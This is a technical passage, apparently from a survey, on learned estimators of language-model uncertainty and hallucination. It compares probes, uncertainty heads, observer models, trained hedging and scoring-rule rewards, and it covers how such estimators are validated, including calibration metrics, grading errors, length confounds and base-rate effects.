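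The mean shift alone scores only 0.834 because it ignores how the numbers in a hidden state vary together for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the topic of the answer. Under standard assumptions, the best direction is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean shift and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to noisy directions. But a hidden state with 4,000 numbers has a covariance matrix with about eight million distinct entries, and a few thousand answers can't determine them all. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. It raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, which is 73% of the way to the best single regression, so most of the full classifier's improvement over the mean shift comes from handling noise better.

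When Lee and colleagues removed the mean shift from the hidden states, logistic regression fell to an AUROC of 0.499, and they conclude that the mean shift is necessary for detection. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the same drop would happen with any data. At zero weights, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. Without that difference, zero weights are the best fit, so the regression learns nothing, even if a more flexible classifier could separate the classes. The similar performance of linear and non-linear classifiers is better evidence for their conclusion.

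The experiments also use paired examples, in which each question comes with a factual answer and a false one that the model reads rather than generates. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe scored 0.943 on such pairs. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction from the pairs to answers the model had generated, AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing. The mean shift in the generated answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A simple probe may still work on generated answers if it trains on them, but the high scores on paired examples don't show how well.

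### Changing the hidden states

A probe can use only the information that the model happens to compute while reading the text. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether it helps to change that computation. They compared three designs, all of which receive the question and the proposed answer and predict whether the answer is correct:

- **Probe.** A small neural network reads the last-layer hidden state, and the language model stays fixed.
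- **LoRA.** The same network sits on top of a language model that is also being adjusted. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights alone.
- **LoRA with a prompt.** The text ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the adjusted model chooses between two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes". This is a trained version of P(True).

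LoRA trains few parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the setting used here, the two matrices that LoRA adds to it have 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many.

The tests used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and six models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe was enough to beat methods without training. When the models wrote their own answers, good results required training that adjusted the language model's features. LoRA with a prompt did best, and it beat the simpler methods even when trained on only 1,000 graded answers. Grouping ten sampled answers by meaning gave good calibration but ranked answers poorly, while asking the model to state a percentage ranked them fairly well but gave poor calibration.

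Adjusting the model can also make it a worse estimator, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving its predictions too far from those of the original model. Averaged over the six models, the penalty lowered ECE from 0.30 to 0.11 and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72, so it improved calibration far more than ranking.

Each training run took one to three GPU-days. At run time, the adjusted model has to process the question and answer after the original model has finished, and the software must switch between two sets of weights. This extra work may not always be necessary, because the frozen probe in the comparison used only the last layer, which is often a poor choice. In the paired-example tests by Lee and colleagues, logistic regression scored 0.918 on the last layer and 0.952 on the best one. A probe on a better layer might have closed part of the gap with the adjusted model.

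*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) changes a language model's hidden states without changing its weights. Every token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. PEP inserts a few extra embeddings that don't correspond to any word, and trains them together with a linear probe so that the hidden state the probe reads separates right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. The extra embeddings act as a learned prompt. With five of them and 4,096 numbers in each, PEP has only 24,577 trainable numbers, including the probe's.

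They compared it with an ordinary linear probe on three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The table gives AUROC for the linear probe and then for the new design:

| Model | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

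Eight of the nine gains were statistically reliable. The exception was the smallest model on MedQA, where neither method did much better than guessing. On TriviaQA, using a larger model improved the new design's results but not the linear probe's. The new design can also make its prediction before the model answers. In eight of nine cases, a version trained on the question alone beat a linear probe that was given the answer.

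Some of the gain may come from comparison with a weak linear probe, which was trained with a popular software library's default, a mild penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues found that a much stronger penalty raised the AUROC of a similar probe from 0.935 to 0.957. That increase of 0.022 is too small to explain the gain of 0.11 on TriviaQA, but it could account for a good part of the smaller gains.

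Prompt embeddings are also much slower to train than an ordinary probe, because every training step has to run the language model. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. By contrast, Lee and colleagues fitted five linear probes to stored hidden states from 5,000 examples in about five seconds. At run time, prompt embeddings can't reuse the hidden states from generation, because the extra embeddings change them, so the model must process the text again with the embeddings in place.

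### Following uncertainty from token to token

One weakness of token probabilities as a sign of truth is that each one takes the preceding text as given. Vazhentsev and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1 8B was asked for the world's most spoken language that isn't an official language of the United States. The model began its answer with "Spanish", which is wrong, and gave that token a low probability. It then repeated the wording of the question, and every later token had a high probability. The uncertainty score based on token probabilities was only 0.06 for the whole sentence.

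What an estimator should track is the chance that a token is right, whatever came before it. In a simplified setting where each token is either right or wrong and depends only on the one before, that chance is

P(right) = P(right | previous right) · P(previous right) + P(right | previous wrong) · P(previous wrong).

Suppose the first token has a 40% chance of being right, and the second has a 99% chance if the first is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The second token's overall chance of being right is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 0.43, but the language model assigns it a probability of about 0.99. The model doesn't provide the 5% figure, and real tokens depend on many earlier ones in complicated ways.

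Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore train a regression, called TAD, to learn the dependence from attention weights. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a language model computes a token's hidden state. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. For each token, TAD receives the attention weights to several preceding tokens, the probabilities of all these tokens, and its own scores for the preceding ones.

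Those scores don't exist until TAD has been trained, so training takes two rounds. The first version uses only token probabilities, and its outputs become inputs for the second. At run time, each token's score is used to compute the next one, and the score for the whole answer is their average. In the "Spanish" example, this raised the uncertainty from 0.06 to 0.75.

TAD gives every token in a training answer the same target, the quality of the whole answer compared with a reference, so it doesn't learn which tokens are wrong. For many tasks the target is a similarity score, such as a translation quality score, so TAD's output isn't always a probability of being correct.

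Vazhentsev and colleagues tested TAD on ten datasets of summaries, translations and answers to questions, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the most uncertain ones are removed. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. They report that TAD did substantially better than both scores that require no training and earlier learned estimators, including SAPLMA. TAD needs no extra samples because it uses attention weights already computed during generation, and its regression model is either linear or a small neural network.

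### Checking long answers piece by piece

A single score isn't very helpful for a biography in which four of thirty claims are false. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) score each claim separately with what they call an uncertainty head. Like TAD, it uses attention weights, but only those to a few preceding tokens (two to five worked best), along with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer, the same type of network as the language model, processes these numbers for the whole text. It also receives a marker for the tokens in the claim being scored, averages its results over those tokens, and outputs the probability that the claim is unsupported.

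The training data came from biographies of fairly famous people, written by language models. GPT-4o split each biography into claims and graded them as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. Grading one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100.

They measured performance as PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the estimator flags. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall, so guessing scores the share of claims that are unsupported. On new biographies by Mistral 7B Instruct, the results were:

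| Method | Main input | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 0.29 |
| Token entropy | token probabilities | 0.42 |
| Claim-conditioned probability (unlearned) | token probabilities | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.54 |
| Lookback Lens | share of attention paid to the prompt | 0.56 |
| Factoscope | hidden states and candidate tokens at each layer | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty head | attention weights and token probabilities | 0.66 |

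For Gemma 2 9B, the uncertainty head scored 0.46 and the next best method scored 0.36. These scores are lower than Mistral's because only 13% of the claims were unsupported, which made them harder to find. Relative to guessing, the head did better on Gemma than on Mistral.

Its advantage comes partly from leaving out hidden states. Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same transformer on different inputs and tested each version on validation biographies. Attention weights and token probabilities together gave a PR-AUC of 0.64, and hidden states alone gave 0.58. Adding hidden states to the other two inputs reduced the score to 0.59. Estimators that received hidden states began to memorise the training data after one to three passes, probably because hidden states contain a lot of detail about the subject of the text. Those that received only attention inputs could train for more than ten passes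 without memorising the data.

GPT-4o graded both the training and test claims, so these scores partly measure how well each method predicts GPT-4o's grades. This is less of a problem for the ranking of the methods than for their scores, because all the learned methods trained on the same grades.

The head has about 10 million parameters, takes 40 megabytes of memory and adds 5% to the time it takes to generate the text. The 5% excludes splitting the text into claims. Shelmanov and colleagues expect a small specialised model to do this with negligible overhead, but they used GPT-4o in their experiments. They have released trained heads for Mistral, Llama and Gemma models.

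Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoid the splitting step in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their linear probe reads the hidden state at each token and predicts whether the token belongs to an invented or mistaken entity, such as a name, date or citation. It can flag a false date while the model is still writing. They also tried adding LoRA to improve detection and, as Mrykhin and Malykh note, used a penalty to preserve the way the model writes. Scoring entities takes less computation than scoring claims, but it works for only some errors. If a model writes that a drug raises blood pressure when it lowers it, there may be no wrong name or date to flag.

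### Using a different model to judge

If a commercial service hides its model's internals, an estimator can use the hidden states of a different model that reads the finished answer.

Early results suggested that one model could estimate the uncertainty of another model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama did. A classifier that used general-purpose text embeddings, without the answering model's hidden states, also did about as well as a frozen probe. In the TriviaQA tests by Mrykhin and Malykh, an estimator generally did best on answers from its own model, but the largest model typically gave the best estimates for every model's answers, not just its own.

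Rathmayr and colleagues built an estimator entirely on this idea, for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Their "observer" is a language model that reads the documents, the question and the response, and generates nothing. The estimator then works in four steps:

1. Take the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, for the tokens of the response only, and average them.
2. Rescale each number so that all of them have the same average and spread over the training data.
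3. Compress the result to 512 numbers that retain as much of the variation as possible.
4. Apply logistic regression to get the probability that some part of the response is unsupported.

The estimator was trained on 15,090 hand-annotated responses from RAGTruth and tested on 2,700 more from the same six generators. With Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, AUROC was 0.879. The much larger Qwen2.5 14B raised it only slightly, to 0.894. ECE was between 0.07 and 0.09 for all four observers tested.

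Without the compression in step 3, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training responses than on the test responses, a clear sign of memorisation. Compression reduced the difference to about 0.01. A strong penalty on large weights had much the same effect, as it did in the experiments on the mean shift.

A simpler alternative is to ask the observer whether the response contains anything unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues did this and used the probability that the observer would say "yes" as the score, but it worked badly. Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.879 from its hidden states, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.418, compared with 0.888. Both methods require one pass through the same model, so the hidden states contained information that the observer's answer did not reflect. Each observer was tested with only one question wording, which isn't a thorough test of prompting,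 but the gap is large for all four.

At run time, the estimator needs one pass of the observer, which took 60 milliseconds per response for the smallest observer and 198 for the largest on an A100 GPU. Averaging the estimator with LettuceDetect, a model that marks unsupported words in a text, raised the AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924. Rathmayr and colleagues chose some of their settings on the test data, but estimate that picking the best combination inflated the AUROC by only about 0.002.

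These scores are much better than those for TriviaQA or MedQA, but the task is different. The observer is given the source documents and only has to detect whether the response departs from them, whereas an estimator judging an answer about someone's birthday has no document to check it against.

### Models that state their own confidence

A language model can also learn to express uncertainty in its answer, so the reader doesn't need access to the model's internals or a separate estimator.

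Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained Qwen3-8B to use phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain, but". They sampled ten answers from the model to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers disagreed. Larger commercial models then wrote 40 sentences for each question, giving the reference answer at the assigned level of confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 pairs with LoRA. To evaluate the hedges, they built a small model that scores how confident a sentence sounds, based on human readers' judgments of similar sentences.

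On other SimpleQA questions, training raised AUROC from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered ECE only from 0.78 to 0.76, leaving the model severely overconfident. The improvement was much larger on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, where AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. Oddly, the gain was smaller on SimpleQA, even though the training questions came from it. Because the training target is disagreement between samples, the method also has semantic entropy's weakness with mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

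Some models can estimate their uncertainty without being trained to do so. When Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if uncertain, its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction hardly changed GPT-5's results.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train on correctness instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* with its answer and set the reward to

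*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true probability *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and stating 0.9 earns 0.27.

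The first term, *c*, is also necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, honest reporting earns *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues report that this training greatly improved calibration without making answers less accurate. Most of the extra computation is in training, since reinforcement learning requires generating and checking many answers. At run time the model only has to produce some additional text.

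### Inputs, targets and costs

| Design | Input | Target | Access needed at run time | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) head | Question | Chance that the model can answer correctly | Model weights | Very small |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Truth of a statement | Hidden states | Very small |
| Semantic entropy probe | One hidden state | High or low semantic entropy | Hidden states | Very small |
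| LoRA with a prompt | Question and answer | Correctness of the answer | Weights of the judging model | A second reading of the text |
| Prompt embedding probe | Question, with or without the answer | Correctness of the answer | Weights of the judging model | Another pass over the text |
| TAD | Attention weights and token probabilities | Quality of the whole answer | Attention weights | A small regression for each token |
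| Uncertainty head | Attention weights and token probabilities | Support for each claim | Attention weights | About 5%, plus splitting into claims |
| Entity probe | Hidden state at each token | Invented or mistaken entities | Hidden states | Very small |
| Observer probe | Documents, question and response | Support for the whole response | Text only, plus an observer to run | 60 to 198 milliseconds |
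| Trained hedging | Question | Agreement between samples | Text only | A few words |
| Scoring-rule reward | Question | Correctness of the answer | Text only | Some additional text |

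## How is an estimator validated?

Researchers validate an estimator by comparing its estimates with the grades of held-out answers. They need separate measures of calibration, discrimination, and the results when a program acts on the estimates. They also need reliable grades, as some published scores are due more to grading errors than to the method being tested.

### The measures

Suppose an estimator has rated five answers. Each answer has a rating *q* and a grade *c*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

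| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating *q* | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Grade *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ECE measures calibration in bins of answers with similar ratings:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average rating in the bin|.

With two bins split at 0.5, answers A to D share the upper bin. Their average rating is 0.75 and three of the four are right, so the gap is zero. Answer E is alone in the lower bin, with a gap of 0.3. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With ten bins of equal width, each answer has its own bin and ECE rises to 0.34. Five answers make a very small test, but the choice of bins and chance also affect ECE on larger tests. If a perfectly calibrated estimator rates 100 answers at 80%, the typical gap in that bin is still about three percentage points.

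The Brier score, which can serve as a training loss, also works as a test measure:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *c*)².

The Brier score here is 0.158. Lower is better, and an estimator that gave every answer the base rate of 0.6 would score 0.24. Computing the Brier score requires no bins, but it improves with both calibration and discrimination, so the score alone doesn't show which of them is at fault.

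AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(right answer has the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal).

The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs (D and C are the exception), so AUROC is 0.83.

The remaining measures apply to selective prediction, in which a program shows an answer only if its rating reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of answers that reach the threshold. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A threshold of 0.65 lets through A, B and C, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is one third.

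The area under the risk–coverage curve averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. With *n* answers,

area = (1/*n*) Σ (error rate among the *k* highest-rated answers), for *k* = 1 to *n*.

For the five answers, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the area is 0.20. A perfect ranking would give 0.13, and a random one would give 0.40 on average, the same as the overall error rate. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore gets a smaller area even with a useless estimator, so comparing areas between models can be misleading.

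Target calibration error checks whether a threshold keeps its promise:

target calibration error = |selective risk obtained − selective risk the threshold was tuned for|.

Suppose a developer can accept a 10% error rate and finds a threshold that gives exactly 10% on a batch of graded answers. If 16% of the answers above the threshold are wrong on new questions, the target calibration error is 0.06. It helps to report the direction too, since 16% exceeds the developer's limit, while 4% would give the same calibration error but only mean that the program abstained too often. The measure matters most at strict error limits, where a handful of confident errors can be enough to reach the limit.

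### Zero calibration error, two misjudged groups

An estimator can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence is wrong for every topic. For example, if an estimator assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and the model is right on 95% of history answers and 65% of law answers, its confidence is 15 points too low for history and 15 points too high for law. If half the answers are about history and half are about law, these errors cancel and ECE is zero, because 80% of all the answers are right. AUROC is 0.5 because all the ratings are tied.

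A better estimator would assign 95% to history questions and 65% to law questions. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE doesn't distinguish it from the constant estimator. AUROC and the Brier score do, since AUROC rises to 0.73 and the Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.138. With the better estimator, a program can answer only the history questions, for 50% coverage and a 5% error rate, whereas abstaining based on the constant estimator can't reduce the error rate.

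The ECE of zero also depends on the mix of questions. If law made up 80% of them, the same language model would get only 71% of the answers right, and the same constant estimator would have an ECE of 0.09.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

It is easy to check history and law separately if each question carries a subject label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such groups without labels. Their method has three steps:

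1. For each graded answer, compute the residual, *c* − *q*. In the example above, it is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one.
2. Train a small neural network that takes the language model's last-layer hidden state for the prompt and assigns the prompt a position in a new space.
3. At any position, average the residuals of the training answers nearby, with closer ones counting for more. A positive average means the model is underconfident there, and a negative one means it is overconfident.

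Training adjusts the network to maximise the squares of these local averages. If the network places history and law in separate neighbourhoods, the averages are +0.15 and −0.15, and the mean square is 0.0225. If it mixes them evenly, the averages are zero. Putting every answer in its own neighbourhood would raise the mean square to 0.16, but only by fitting random variation in individual answers. A penalty on neighbourhoods with fewer than the equivalent of 20 answers prevents this.

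In a simulation with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the usual calibration plot looked nearly perfect, but the local estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to language models on four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the medical set MedMCQA. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the model predicts which one a person preferred. They report results for twelve base models (models with no training beyond pretraining) with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Their appendix names only ten. The confidence scores were the models' own probabilities for the answer options.

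One study tested 48 combinations of twelve models and four datasets. For each combination, it measured a smoothed version of ECE separately in the overconfident and underconfident regions, then compared the worse region's error with the error on the whole test set. In 18 combinations, the worse region's error was higher by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test answers on average. Other combinations were about equally overconfident throughout. In several model families, the larger models had more uneven calibration, perhaps because their abilities improve faster in some subjects than in others.

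A search for bad regions will find some by chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the search on six combinations after shuffling the training and validation labels. For Ministral-3 14B on HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 0.117 with real labels to 0.000 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on the same data, it fell from 0.135 to only 0.063. A gap just above 0.06 therefore isn't strong evidence of a hidden region, and the count of 18 may be somewhat too high, although the largest gaps look real.

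They also used the local averages to correct the models' confidence. This reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without making calibration worse elsewhere. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which map each score to a probability regardless of the question, improved calibration overall on the test set but often worsened it for answers that were already well calibrated. Like any remapping of a single score, neither could separate history from law in the example above.

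We can't tell from any of this how uneven a learned estimator would be. A probe that reads hidden states can give different outputs for history and law questions, so it may already remove some of the unevenness on the questions it was trained on.

### When nearly every score is high

A low ECE can also come from a model that is usually right and always confident. If a model gets 95% of easy questions right and every answer has a score of 0.97, its ECE is only 0.02. On a hard test with 40% accuracy, the same scores would give an ECE of 0.57.

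In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compare two calibration plots from real results, one in which answers with higher scores are more often right and one in which score and correctness have no meaningful relationship. The second has the lower ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC. They recommend reporting ECE only together with a calibration plot and other measures.

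The benchmark covers up to 20 open models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. The models range from base models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. "Long-form" here means that a model writes out its reasoning before a short final answer. For multiple-choice questions, the model judges each option separately as correct or incorrect, which prevents it from favouring whichever option comes first. The benchmark uses 250 questions per dataset and ten responses to each prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses. The final answers are easy to check against a key, so grading errors are much less of a concern than with free text.

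Müller and colleagues tested four scores that need no training:

- The share of the ten responses that gave the same answer was by far the best calibrated. Answers that came up more often were more often right, in both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic datasets.
- Percentages that the models stated in words clustered on a few high values. They had no meaningful relationship with correctness in models tuned to follow instructions, and did somewhat better in some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss.
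- P(True) was close to 1 for almost everything in several models.
- Claim-conditioned probability multiplies a confidence score for every token, so it shrinks towards zero as responses get longer. At 0.98 per token, a response of 300 tokens would score about 0.002.

A separate experiment used the probabilities that models assign to the letters of multiple-choice options. In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter. Reasoning models differed by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread the probability more and were better calibrated, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral models tended to concentrate it on one option.

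The good result for agreement between samples is a little surprising because, as Müller and colleagues mention, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reported that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning both break this kind of calibration. The results may not conflict, since the two papers use different questions and prompts, and accepting or rejecting one option at a time is a different task from producing an answer. For learned estimators, the benchmark mainly supplies a baseline, which is the share of samples that agree. An estimator that does worse than this baseline is only worth using because it takes less compute.

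### When the grades are wrong

Grading errors affect a test score differently depending on whether they are random. Suppose half of the answers are right and the grader reverses each grade with probability *p*. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives the result:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

With *p* at 10%, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both methods look worse, but the better one still scores higher. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this calculation that also covers unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are right, the same error rate lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.70.

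The ranking of methods becomes unreliable when the same irrelevant feature affects both the grader and the estimator. Suppose that half of 100 answers are short and half are long, and that half of each group are correct. An estimator that simply gives short answers higher confidence has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. If the grader fails every long answer, it passes only the 25 short, correct ones, and the same estimator gets an AUROC of 0.83.

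Grading by word overlap can mark correct answers wrong because of their length. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of *n* words that includes that word has a ROUGE-L score of 2/(*n* + 1). At the conventional cut-off of 0.3, every such answer with six or more words is marked wrong.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured the effect on published detection methods. They graded answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three question datasets, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. All six methods they tested were unlearned. The table gives the average AUROC of four of them under each grader:

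| Score | Llama: overlap → judge | Mistral: overlap → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore (consistency of hidden states across samples) | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Effective rank (number of directions in which hidden states vary) | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |

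On both models, EigenScore beats semantic entropy under word overlap but loses to it under the judge. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a fall of 31%, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. The method lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Not every score fell, and the differences generally shrank when the prompt included five example answers, which made the models' answers look more like the references.

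The judge also makes mistakes. Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The people confirmed 74% of the answers the judge had flagged as hallucinations and 40% of those ROUGE-L had flagged. ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample, where it disagrees with the judge less often.

### The length of the answer

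Santilli and colleagues looked at length more closely and included learned estimators. They tested eight methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets, and instructed the models to answer in one brief sentence. They collected four human grades for each of 450 answers. Agreement between people, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 to 0.86. A language model used as a judge agreed with people almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L's agreement with people was only about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3, and zero with 0.5, another common cut-off.

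They trained the same kind of probe twice, once on grades from word overlap and once on grades from the judge. The correlations below run from −1 to 1:

| Probe's training grades | Correlation of confidence with answer length | Correlation of confidence with the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Language-model judge | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The probe trained on word overlap had mostly learned to prefer short answers, and a test that also used word overlap would have scored it higher for this. The probability of the whole answer also depended on length, with a correlation of −0.9, because it is the product of one probability per token. Santilli et al., in *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, had already traced the conflicting conclusions of two published comparisons to uncertainty scores and answer grades both depending on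 length.

The evidence conflicts on whether length is ever a real sign of error. In the tests by Santilli and colleagues, ranking answers by length alone did well under word overlap but came last under the judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, average length over several samples reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral even under the judge, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The first set of tests asked for one-sentence answers, which may have removed most of the useful variation in length. The second counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is often longer than a two-word answer. Length may therefore be a real clue in some settings, but if an estimator does no better than a word count, there is no evidence that it detects anything else. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, which adds no facts. Under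 word overlap, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Researchers can choose from many graders, so they can pick one that favours a particular method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that perplexity was among the three best of 14 methods in 12.5% of the tests when grades were averaged over several judges, but in 44% with the most favourable grader. Even without picking a judge for its results, relying on a single one adds noise to the AUROC, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, so a lead of 0.02 may be due to noise. Averaging the AUROC over four different judges roughly halves that noise.

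A judge can share other biases with an estimator. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the estimator, because the model's mistakes would then count as successes. They also suspect that a judge's bias toward certain writing styles could favour methods that express confidence in words.

### What to report

A reader needs at least this much to judge an estimator:

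- **The test answers.** How many there are, what share is right, and whether they come from the same datasets as the training answers. If the test mixes several kinds of task, each needs its own result, because the type of task may predict the label. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, propose guidelines for such tests.
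- **The grader.** Its instructions or cut-off, and its agreement with people on a sample of the test answers. About 100 human grades were enough in the comparison by Ilia and Aziz.
- **Ranking and probabilities.** AUROC and the Brier score, plus ECE with the bins stated and a calibration plot that gives the number of answers in each bin.
- **Behaviour at a threshold.** The risk–coverage curve, and the target calibration error for a threshold chosen before the test.
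- **Calibration within groups.** Separate figures by subject and answer length, and ideally a search for groups that have no label.
- **Simple baselines.** The base rate, answer length, token probability and a language model asked to judge the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that such a judge was competitive with specialised detectors on answers based on retrieved documents.
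- **Margins of error.** The variation across test answers, training runs and, where a language model does the grading, judges.

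## Why does training on easy questions make an estimator overconfident?

An estimator learns how often answers with particular features were right in its training data, and this frequency depends partly on how easy the training questions were. If the language model got 90% of them right, even an answer with features that suggest an error was probably right. On harder questions, an answer with the same features may well be wrong, but the estimator still outputs the higher probability it learned from the easy ones. Lenient grading also causes overconfidence, but easy training questions do so even when every grade is correct.

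### The base rate in every estimate

The base rate is the share of answers in a dataset that are correct. To see how it affects an estimate, imagine an estimator that checks only whether an answer contains a "hesitation", a token to which the language model gave a low probability. Suppose 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers contain one. A hesitation is then five times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one.

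Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the base rate:

P(right | feature) / P(wrong | feature) = [P(feature | right) / P(feature | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)].

In training data where 90% of answers are right, the odds before looking at the feature are 9 to 1. A hesitation multiplies them by 1/5, which gives 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. On new questions where only 40% of answers are right, the starting odds are 2 to 3. The same hesitation lowers them to 0.133 to 1, or about 12%. The counts for 1,000 answers in each setting are:

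| | Training: right, wrong | Share right | New questions: right, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 90, 50 | 64% | 40, 300 | 12% |
| No hesitation | 810, 50 | 94% | 360, 300 | 55% |

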